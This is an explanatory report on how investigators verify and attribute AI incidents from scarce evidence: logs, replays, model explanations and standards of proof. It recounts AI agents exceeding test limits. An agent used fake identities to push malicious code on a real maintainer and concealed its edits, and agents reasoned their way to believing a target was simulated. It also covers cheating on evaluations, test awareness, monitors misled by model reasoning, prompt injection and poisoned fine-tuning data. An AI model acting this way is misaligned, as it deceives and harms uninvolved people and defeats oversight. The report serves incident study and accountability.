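# Establishing what happened in AI incidents when evidence is scarce

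## What counts as an AI incident, and why is it hard to establish what happened?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. US forces were using an AI system to help choose targets in the campaign, but its role in choosing the school is still unsettled. On 23 October, EconoTimes reported in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) that the Pentagon had not published its inquiry's findings.

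An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm. An incident can be as serious as an airstrike, but most are far smaller, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance or a lawyer filing a motion full of court judgments that a chatbot made up. Investigators then have to verify and attribute the incident, often without the records that would establish what happened. Verification means establishing that a reported event took place as described. Attribution means tracing the event to a particular AI system, the operator who used it, the developer who built it, or a cause. An investigator can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

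Older industries such as aviation and nuclear power have institutions that routinely collect and analyse their failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) describes starting work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, because AI companies had no shared record of failures and were repeating the same mistakes. The plan was for companies and governments to contribute their own incident data, but McGregor writes that eight years later this has not happened as planned.

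### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The definition above follows *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper lists four kinds of harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. These categories are broad enough to include psychological harm, under health, and financial loss, under property. The AI system may lead to the harm "directly or indirectly".

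In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to harm but did not, as hazards. They also distinguish "serious" incidents, such as those involving a death. Legal duties to report often start at this level.

The AI Incident Database defines "incident" more broadly than the OECD does. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines it as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. In one of the guide's examples, a fraudster clones a voice, and a bank employee steps in as the victim is about to transfer money. This counts as an incident in the database because it is a near harm, but under the OECD's definition it is a hazard because no money was transferred, unless the victim's distress was severe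 enough to count as harm to health.

The definitions also differ on harm from development. Perset and Aranda include the example of training a model on proprietary material, which may infringe copyright before anyone has used the model. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to log an event merely because someone collected data for AI training; an AI component must have helped produce the harm. They also exclude some cases of near harm. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

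Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and their own working definition includes near misses. Two counts of "AI incidents" may therefore cover different kinds of events. The OECD's distinction between harm and near harm is more useful to an investigator because the two need different proof. Harm leaves a victim, a loss or a wreck, but establishing a near miss requires an argument about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as if the bank employee had been away.

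The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms, so an entry records that a public source describes a harm in which AI played a part. Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not independently adjudicate every claim. The OECD's definition requires the harm to be real, but Perset and Aranda do not say how to establish that it happened.

### Four questions that reports run together

A headline such as "AI bombs school" combines four separate questions: whether the event occurred, whether an AI system was involved, whether the AI's behaviour caused the harm, and who is responsible.

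A law firm might file a motion citing a judgment that does not exist. The court's docket proves that the motion was filed and when. The firm may admit that a lawyer used an AI tool but not name the tool, so AI was certainly involved but its developer is unknown. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to guess the developer from the firm's client list or a product's popularity. The admission also does not prove that the tool invented the citation, since a lawyer could have garbled a real one. Even with a full transcript of what the user typed and what the tool produced, people would still disagree about how much to blame the lawyer for not checking the citation.

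That a strike hit Minab is about as certain as anything in wartime can be, but the details are less certain. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, Hürriyet Daily News reported in March. That month, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials as saying that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that US forces carried out the attack. The Intercept put the dead at 175 or more, the UN mission at 157 and the Iranian authorities at 168. Some official figures are also internally inconsistent. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) relays an announcement by the Iranian judiciary's news agency that at least 110 schoolchildren died, but the agency's breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120.

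It is harder to establish whether AI was involved. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, to identify top-priority targets. This is evidence about the campaign as a whole and does not show that Maven proposed the school as a target. According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had included the school site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. If they are right, Maven was involved, but the evidence is unnamed officials' accounts of a document that outsiders cannot read.

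The role of Claude, Anthropic's large language model, is even less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder wrote in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither is about the school. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role Claude had played.

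The published accounts point to a chain of causes that began long before the war. Military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the Iranian force whose naval base stood next door. According to US press reports that the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, treats the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. The reports summarised by 凤凰网 add a third, excessive reliance on AI.

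Atherton and McGregor suggest a rough test for cases like this, which is to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A planner working by hand from the same records would have seen the same false label and might well have picked the same building. But Maven reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and someone with hours to spend might have looked at a recent photograph. The public evidence does not show which of these would have happened. It supports the claim that Maven passed on an error, but not the stronger claim that Maven caused the strike.

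Several parties have stated positions on responsibility. The retired general David Petraeus said he believes a human made the final decision. Officials said that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, a standard of proof common in UN fact-finding and lower than that required for a criminal conviction. This finding concerns the conduct of the state that fired the missiles and does not establish whether the software made a difference.

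### Why the evidence is scarce

Some records are never created. McGregor argues that the companies best placed to explain an AI failure have a reason not to write the explanation down, because an opponent in a lawsuit could demand it. Bloomberg reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site in Minab before the strike, so investigators have no assessment from them to consult.

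Other records disappear over time. Computer systems automatically record their operation in logs, but if a company deletes these after 30 days, they will be gone when someone complains after 60. Web pages and posts can vanish too. Atherton and McGregor steer editors towards archived or otherwise recoverable documents and away from screenshots of unknown origin.

Where good records survive, a single interested party often holds them. Officials who took part in the Minab inquiry said that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Associated Press noted in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that there was still no final public accounting more than 120 days later. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had been used to identify the school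 as a target, according to Air Force Times. In October, another member of Congress was still asking when the findings would appear. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

Secrecy also makes it harder to establish what happened. In war, it comes from both sides. The Pentagon kept its inquiry private, and an internet blackout in Iran and a lack of access hampered Amnesty's research. Similar conditions surround the 2020 fighting in Libya, where a UN panel reported the use of drones that could attack without a link to an operator. In commerce, the undisclosed detail may be as small as the name of the drafting tool a law firm used.

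When records are missing, running the system again often works for a mechanical part but is less reliable for a chatbot. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer, and its developer may have changed the model since the incident. Atherton and McGregor caution that a product may change substantially while keeping its name, so the 2022 and 2026 versions may not be technically identical. Failing to reproduce a harmful answer is therefore weak evidence that the system never gave it.

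Finally, some of the available material is false. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause or revise a record when a forensic report turns out to be a forgery, or when experts dispute whether a video is a deepfake. People can also create false evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. EconoTimes illustrated its article on Minab with a picture of broken masonry around the damaged school, and labelled it as AI-generated in the caption. If someone copies the picture without the caption, readers could mistake it for a photograph of the real damage.

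### What an inquiry is for

How much missing evidence an inquiry can tolerate depends on its purpose. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They distinguish learning from accountability and find that few reporting systems serve both, because the two purposes call for opposite designs. In their example, companies that voluntarily report their own failures to a regulator stop doing so if the regulator can fine them for what they report.

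An inquiry meant to draw lessons from a failure needs to find out how it happened, including details that are embarrassing but not incriminating. It can use near misses and testimony from people who will speak only in confidence. US aviation is set up to support this kind of inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the confidential reporting system for aviation staff and can guarantee their anonymity. In Minab, an investigator trying to learn from the failure would ask why an observation from 2019 never reached the database that planners used in 2026, rather than who should lose their job over it.

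Blaming a person or a company requires establishing who approved the target, what that person had seen, and what the rules required. The accused can contest each of these points, so the evidence has to withstand challenge. An anonymous account that would satisfy a safety engineer may be useless for this purpose. So may a log file if nobody can show its chain of custody, the documented history of who held it and what they did to it.

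Sanctions, such as asset freezes and travel bans, require a link between a named party and a prohibited act. If the act is the supply of a weapon to a country under embargo, a serial number and a shipping document may be enough. The case doesn't depend on how the weapon's software behaved after delivery, so a sanctions inquiry may never examine the software.

A public record has the lowest threshold and the widest use. It can include an allegation if it is labelled as one. Atherton and McGregor require at least one source that supports the essential event, and they ask editors to keep allegations, admissions and official findings apart. Above all, the record should be precise about the date, the place, the people harmed and the origin of each claim, so that someone with better evidence can correct it later. It is a poor basis for punishment, and it often lacks the technical detail that engineers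 need to learn from an incident. Wei and Heim find this shortcoming in existing AI incident databases, and they suggest building more than one system to serve both learning and accountability.

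## What evidence does an AI system leave behind?

When a user sends a request to an AI assistant, the software around the model first assembles the model's input. This usually includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the conversation so far, and sometimes passages from a store of documents. The model then produces text. If the system is an agent, some of that text is commands, which the software carries out with tools such as a browser or a payment system before returning the results to the model. Each step can leave a trace, which may last from less than a second to several years, and different parties hold these traces.

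*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks these traces in an "order of volatility", with nine layers from the most fleeting to the most stable. The ranking adapts a digital forensics rule under which investigators copy a computer's working memory before its disk because the memory disappears first.

| Layer | What it can help to prove | How long it lasts |
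|---|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chip | What the model was computing as it produced an output | Often gone within one request |
| Assembled input | Exactly what the model received, including any hidden instructions | Gone with the request unless someone logged it |
| Network and tool traffic in transit | What an agent sent out and what came back | Only live capture preserves it |
| Memory of the host computer | What state the agent software was in | Until the software stops or reuses the memory |
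| Serving logs | When a request arrived, which model handled it, what it returned | As long as the operator keeps them, if they exist |
| Document store | Whether a false or planted document was available to the model | Persists, but changes with every update |
| Tool-call records and agent memory | What an agent did, and in what order | Persists if the software recorded it |
| Weights | Whether the model itself tends to misbehave | Stable for whoever holds them |
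| Training data and its history | Where such a tendency came from | The most stable layer |

### What each kind of record can prove

Weights, the numbers in a model that training adjusts, are easy to preserve. A developer can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it later to show that a copy is genuine. But ordinary use does not change the weights, so they hold no record of any particular conversation. They can help show that a model tends to behave in a certain way, though an investigator needs logs, tool-call records or a transcript to verify that an event took place.

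Logs are the obvious place to start, though Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the difficulty is often whether they exist rather than how to obtain them. Tool-call records can be stronger evidence because the tool often belongs to someone else. If an agent's records show a payment, the bank should have its own record of it, and a match would corroborate the agent's record because the bank's doesn't depend on it.

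System prompts and document stores are harder to rely on because operators keep changing them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations in May 2025. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. An investigator who saw only a corrected prompt would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, if someone plants a false document in a store and removes it before the investigator copies the store, the copy will not contain it.

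A transcript can show the model's input, written reasoning, commands and results in order, and it can last for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. One happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a relevant set. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

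People harmed by an AI system rarely hold any of this evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the most fleeting evidence usually survives only if someone set up recording beforehand. The most stable evidence, which is often the best guide to the cause, usually stays with the developer.

### One failure seen from three positions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by how much access the investigator has. White-box access covers a model's internals and training data, which its developer normally has. Grey-box access covers only deployment records, such as logs, system prompts and tool-call records. Companies that run someone else's model usually have this level of access, and they are often the first to detect an incident. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. Real cases may not fit these categories exactly. For example,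 an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt.

At each level, investigators collect the evidence, preserve it with a documented chain of custody, analyse it, and report what they found and how confident they are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow an invented case through these four phases. A financial advisory firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. The cause could also be a corrupted document in the store, a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads), a model update, or weak checks on transactions.

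The firm has grey-box access. It collects its logs, prompts, customer histories, document store, tool-call records and the results of its transaction checks. It freezes the document store and exports the records with hashes and timestamps. It finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured. These findings make two of the explanations less likely, although the firm may have configured the checks too loosely. The firm can report with medium confidence how the failure passed through its system, but it cannot examine the model.

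The model provider has white-box access. It preserves signed copies of the weights and fine-tuning data, then uses training-data attribution to estimate which examples contributed to the behaviour. The results suggest that poisoned fine-tuning examples were the cause, and the provider reports this with high confidence.

The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It can preserve transcripts and the version name that the provider reports, but then learns that the provider has already updated the model. It can use a surrogate, a substitute model built to imitate the original, to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic. But it cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused the behaviour, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

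The firm's final report combines its own findings with the provider's and grades each claim separately. But the regulator's low grade mostly concerns attribution. Saved conversations and a bank's record of the transaction could still verify the event itself to a high standard. The provider's high grade also seems generous. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that training-data attribution is often approximate in large models and hard to reproduce independently. The provider may also have a stake in the result, because its liability could depend on who supplied the poisoned examples. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework across many real investigations.

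### What companies should keep

In the invented case, the firm could investigate because it had kept its records. Ezell and colleagues set out what developers and operators of agents should retain, based on three kinds of cause an investigator might need to test. System factors include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a faulty tool or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides and acts.

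To test these explanations, they recommend three kinds of information:

- activity logs, which can include user prompts, browsing history and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act;
- system documentation, along with access to the system itself;
- information about the tools that the agent used.

An investigator may need logs, tool information and system documentation to establish what happened. In one example, security testers found that they could send an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft 365 Copilot extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Logs could show that Copilot read the email, and tool information could show what data it had permission to reach. System documentation could explain why no filter had stopped the instructions.

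Ezell and colleagues distinguish the information an incident report should contain from the information companies should keep and provide to investigators on request. They observe that public incident databases usually lack some of the most useful material because it is too sensitive to publish. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require certain companies to keep logs.

Even good records may not show what caused an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had white-box access to the model but could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, may have caused the problem in combination.

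### Why a replay is weak proof

When records are missing, an investigator may try a replay, running the same or a similar model again in a reconstructed situation. The most familiar obstacle is random sampling. If a model does something in one run out of five, there is about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that it won't appear in any of five independent replays. If the behavior occurs once in a thousand runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

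Replays can also mislead when most of them show the same behaviour. In one of the incidents that Anthropic analysed in September, an internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued attacking. An investigator with only the replays would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the model did not stop during the incident.

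The provider may also have updated or retired the model without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model, settings, document store and serving conditions that produced it. A version name in an old log does not provide this link.

Even if the original model's weights have not changed, a replay may run under different conditions because the document store has new entries, a website returns a different page, or the provider routes the request to another model. Recording the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process, is not enough unless these and all other conditions also match. A successful replay shows that a model can behave as reported under the reconstructed conditions, but it does not prove that it did so during the incident.

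### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had unusually good records when one of its own tests went wrong. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. AISI had given AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and without the developers' misuse filters. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, so the event is closer to a near miss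 than an incident under the OECD's definition.

AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, counts nine out-of-scope runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, which is consistent with AISI's total. Researchers at both organisations worked from the same transcripts, so this agreement does not corroborate AISI's findings. GitHub, which hosted the project, provides better support by confirming that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

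It was harder to establish why the model attacked an uninvolved person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's attempt to do so through replays. During long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

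They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator invented the results of the model's commands so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They varied the number of clarifications from 0 to 16 in steps of two and ran 25 replays at each of the nine levels, giving 225 replays for each of ten models.

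Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet with only about four clarifications, it usually answered, when asked, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Together, the ten models continued the attack or prepared to in 42% of replays.

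In the main comparison of seven models, six frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that attacking would harm someone. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

These replays are good evidence about which information changes a model's behaviour, because the researchers controlled what they added, but they are weaker evidence about the original run. The original summary misleadingly described real people and systems with words such as "persona" and "sim", which the researchers replaced with neutral wording before every experiment. Each replay also began with an attack already under way. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limitation in its own replays, where a model may continue harmful behaviour partly because the transcript already contains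 it.

The position of a warning may matter as much as its content. In Anthropic's replays of a separate incident, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of cases when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had received, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. This may help explain why AISI's clarifications, which were inside a long summary, had so little effect on the model's actions.

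AISI also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to the original situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in at most 1% of runs.

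The newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the test. The possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs but much more often in runs of the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate better behaviour from better recognition. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated.

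This obstacle to replay seems to be growing. In November, the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compared figures published by Anthropic. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, the company linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An investigator who replayed an incident with such a model and saw it behave well could not tell whether it would also do so outside a test.

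### Is a model's explanation testimony?

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty". The fake identities are strong evidence of deception, since the maintainer saw accounts for people who did not exist. It is much harder to establish whether the model treated the maintainer as a real person. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model at one point judged GitHub to be "genuinely real" in its written reasoning, yet apparently went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

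A model's written reasoning resembles a note made at the time, because the model produces it before acting, while a later explanation is further from the event. To question a model about an incident, Anthropic cuts the transcript at a chosen point, inserts a question and has the model generate a reply. The model has no memory of the event apart from the transcript, whereas a human witness saw it happen and can be punished for lying about it.

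An AI system's written reasoning can reveal misconduct. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained an explicit plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. But Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model during training for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the misconduct. A chain of thought with no sign of misconduct is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, especially if the investigator does not know how the developer trained the model.

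Anthropic has had to correct a finding that relied on what a model wrote. In July 2026, the company suggested that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic conceded that Claude's statements had not justified so firm a conclusion about its beliefs. By then, the company had tested Mythos 5's stated belief in several ways.

Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository during one incident. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's commands, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. While pursuing its task during the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of actions.

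Another experiment changed the evidence just before the model committed to the upload. Signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action in about 45% of replays either way. A single line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. The model's stated belief was therefore a poor predictor of its actions, except when the evidence was unambiguous.

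The answers to later questions also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of replies normally and 27% when Anthropic described the exchange as private. When it admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A human witness who changed their account like this would lose credibility, but a model could be reacting to the wording rather than trying to deceive.

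Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar bias in the AISI case. They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that a settings file for an AI coding assistant suggested a planted target, although many human programmers use such files. Another was that the year 2026 was evidence of a simulation, although 2026 was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues call these errors a form of "motivated reasoning" because they all favoured continuing the task. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they lacked the training records to test this.

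Investigators should use a model's account of its actions to decide what to check, not as testimony about its motives. The transcript can prove that the model produced the account before a particular action. A later answer from the same model that agrees with its earlier reasoning adds little, because the two are not independent.

The researchers involved still rely heavily on this material. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify it, but say they could not have understood the incident without it. Researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and follow-up answers than replays or tools for reading internal activity, so Anthropic trusts them more. However, new automated monitors that Anthropic tested would have missed the malicious upload, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Investigators are less likely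 to make the same mistake if they establish what the agent did from tool-call records and outside sources before reading its stated reasons.

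## How sure must an investigator be before stating a finding?

The surviving evidence rarely settles a question completely, so an investigator has to decide how sure they must be before stating a finding. Lawyers call this threshold the standard of proof. The UN mission on Minab used a fairly low one, "reasonable grounds to believe". Meeting that standard can justify opening a criminal investigation.

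### Five standards of proof

| Standard | What it requires | Who uses it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material pointing to an event or a person | Police; some UN commissions | Further investigation |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough consistent material for a prudent person to believe it | Many UN commissions; International Criminal Court judges issuing arrest warrants | A published finding; an arrest |
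| Balance of probabilities | More likely true than not | Civil courts; a few UN commissions | Damages |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | US courts in some civil cases | Confinement in a psychiatric hospital, for example |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable alternative | Criminal courts | Conviction and prison |

Only the balance of probabilities has an agreed number, which is anything above 50%.

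Most UN commissions of inquiry have used "reasonable suspicion" or "reasonable grounds to believe" as their standard, according to 2015 guidance from OHCHR, the UN's human rights office. They do not use the criminal standard because they do not decide guilt. UN sanctions panels, which investigate breaches of embargoes, set their own standard.

In practice the two lowest standards, reasonable suspicion and reasonable grounds to believe, are hard to tell apart. A UN team that catalogued crimes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo said that reasonable suspicion required reliable material that pointed to an event having happened and was consistent with what the team had already verified. The commission on Syria defined reasonable grounds to believe in almost the same way. The mission that investigated Israel's 2010 raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza adopted the balance of probabilities, but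 wrote that its members "felt sure of their conclusions", which suggests a much higher standard. Readers therefore learn little from a label such as "balance of probabilities" alone, and OHCHR asks commissions to explain the standard they adopt as well as name it.

### Why the standard rises with the stakes

An investigator can make two kinds of error, stating a false finding or failing to state a true one. Suppose that a false finding does harm *W*, a missed finding does harm *M*, and the claim has probability *p* of being true. Stating the finding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Stating it is the better choice when

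*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, as in a civil lawsuit. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes *W* ten times *M* and puts the threshold at 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold can also fall below 50%. If a false warning about a medical chatbot would take up a hospital's afternoon, but missing a real problem could lead to a death, the hospital should act on the warning even if it is probably false.

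The formula shows why the same evidence might justify a safety warning but not a fine, although courts do not calculate this way and nobody can measure *W* and *M* precisely. Investigators can also reduce *W* by limiting what they publish. The UN commission on Darfur, which used a suspicion standard to identify perpetrators, left its suspects' names out of its public report and left a prosecutor to pursue them.

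A high standard matters most when several explanations fit the same facts. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, which the International Court of Justice decided on 19 November 2026, the judges had to be "fully convinced" that in 2017 Myanmar's forces meant to destroy the Rohingya minority. That intent also had to be the only reasonable inference from the forces' conduct. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the court found genocide by nine votes to six. The six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but thought their aim could reasonably have been forced displacement or collective punishment.

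The judges therefore disagreed more about why the forces acted than about what they did. Investigators of AI incidents can disagree in the same way. The records of the UK AI Security Institute's test clearly show that Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, but there are several reasonable explanations for why it did so.

### How corroboration adds up

Corroboration is support from a source that does not depend on the first one. OHCHR advises investigators to seek two other independent and reliable sources for each piece of information, although one may be enough if the original source is reliable and first-hand. The corroborating source can be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that match an account of torture.

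The effect of each source is easiest to calculate using odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The investigator multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone claims a chatbot gave a patient a dangerous drug dose. Before seeing any reports, an investigator thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each independent report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

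- One report changes the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.
- Two reports change them to 16 to 9, or 64%.
- Three reports change them to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

Two reports would satisfy the balance of probabilities, but three would still fall just short of the 91% threshold derived from Blackstone. If the investigator had started at a probability of 1% instead, three reports would raise it to only about 39%.

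If 20 news sites then copy the first report, the probability remains 31%, because they would have copied it whether or not it was true. An investigator who mistook the 20 articles for independent reports would calculate odds of more than 100 billion to one in favour of the claim.

Many sources are only partly dependent on each other. If two journalists separately interview the same official, the second interview helps show that the first journalist quoted the official correctly, but adds little evidence that the official is right. If the second interview multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, the probability rises from 31% to 40%.

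The claim that Maven recommended the Minab school as a target has fewer independent sources than it appears to. EconoTimes summarized Bloomberg's reporting, so its article adds no evidence. Bloomberg's unnamed sources also provide less support than their number suggests if they all rely on the same internal review. Investigators can check for such dependence by tracing each account back to the person who saw the event or to the original record. Shared mistakes are a useful clue, since two witnesses rarely misspell a name in the same way by chance.

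Sometimes a second source is impossible to find, as in many cases of torture or sexual violence. OHCHR then allows investigators to check whether the account fits what is generally known about the event and the pattern of similar incidents. In the calculation above, a pattern mostly raises the starting probability. A successful replay of an AI model also raises it, but the replay does not count as a second source for the event.

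### When a party withholds or destroys evidence

Critics object that high standards of proof reward parties who hide or destroy evidence. In the chatbot example, the developer's logs might raise the probability from 64% to near certainty. If the developer deletes them, it may still lose a civil lawsuit but could escape any finding that requires clear and convincing evidence.

The same concern has come up in international litigation. In its case against Serbia, Bosnia asked the International Court of Justice to demand the full minutes of a Yugoslav defence council, which Belgrade had released with passages blacked out. The court declined, and in 2007 it found too little proof to hold Serbia responsible for committing genocide. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) notes that the court held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish the massacre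 at Srebrenica. According to Becker and Trapp's *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026), the court had never held a state directly responsible for committing genocide until the Myanmar judgment.

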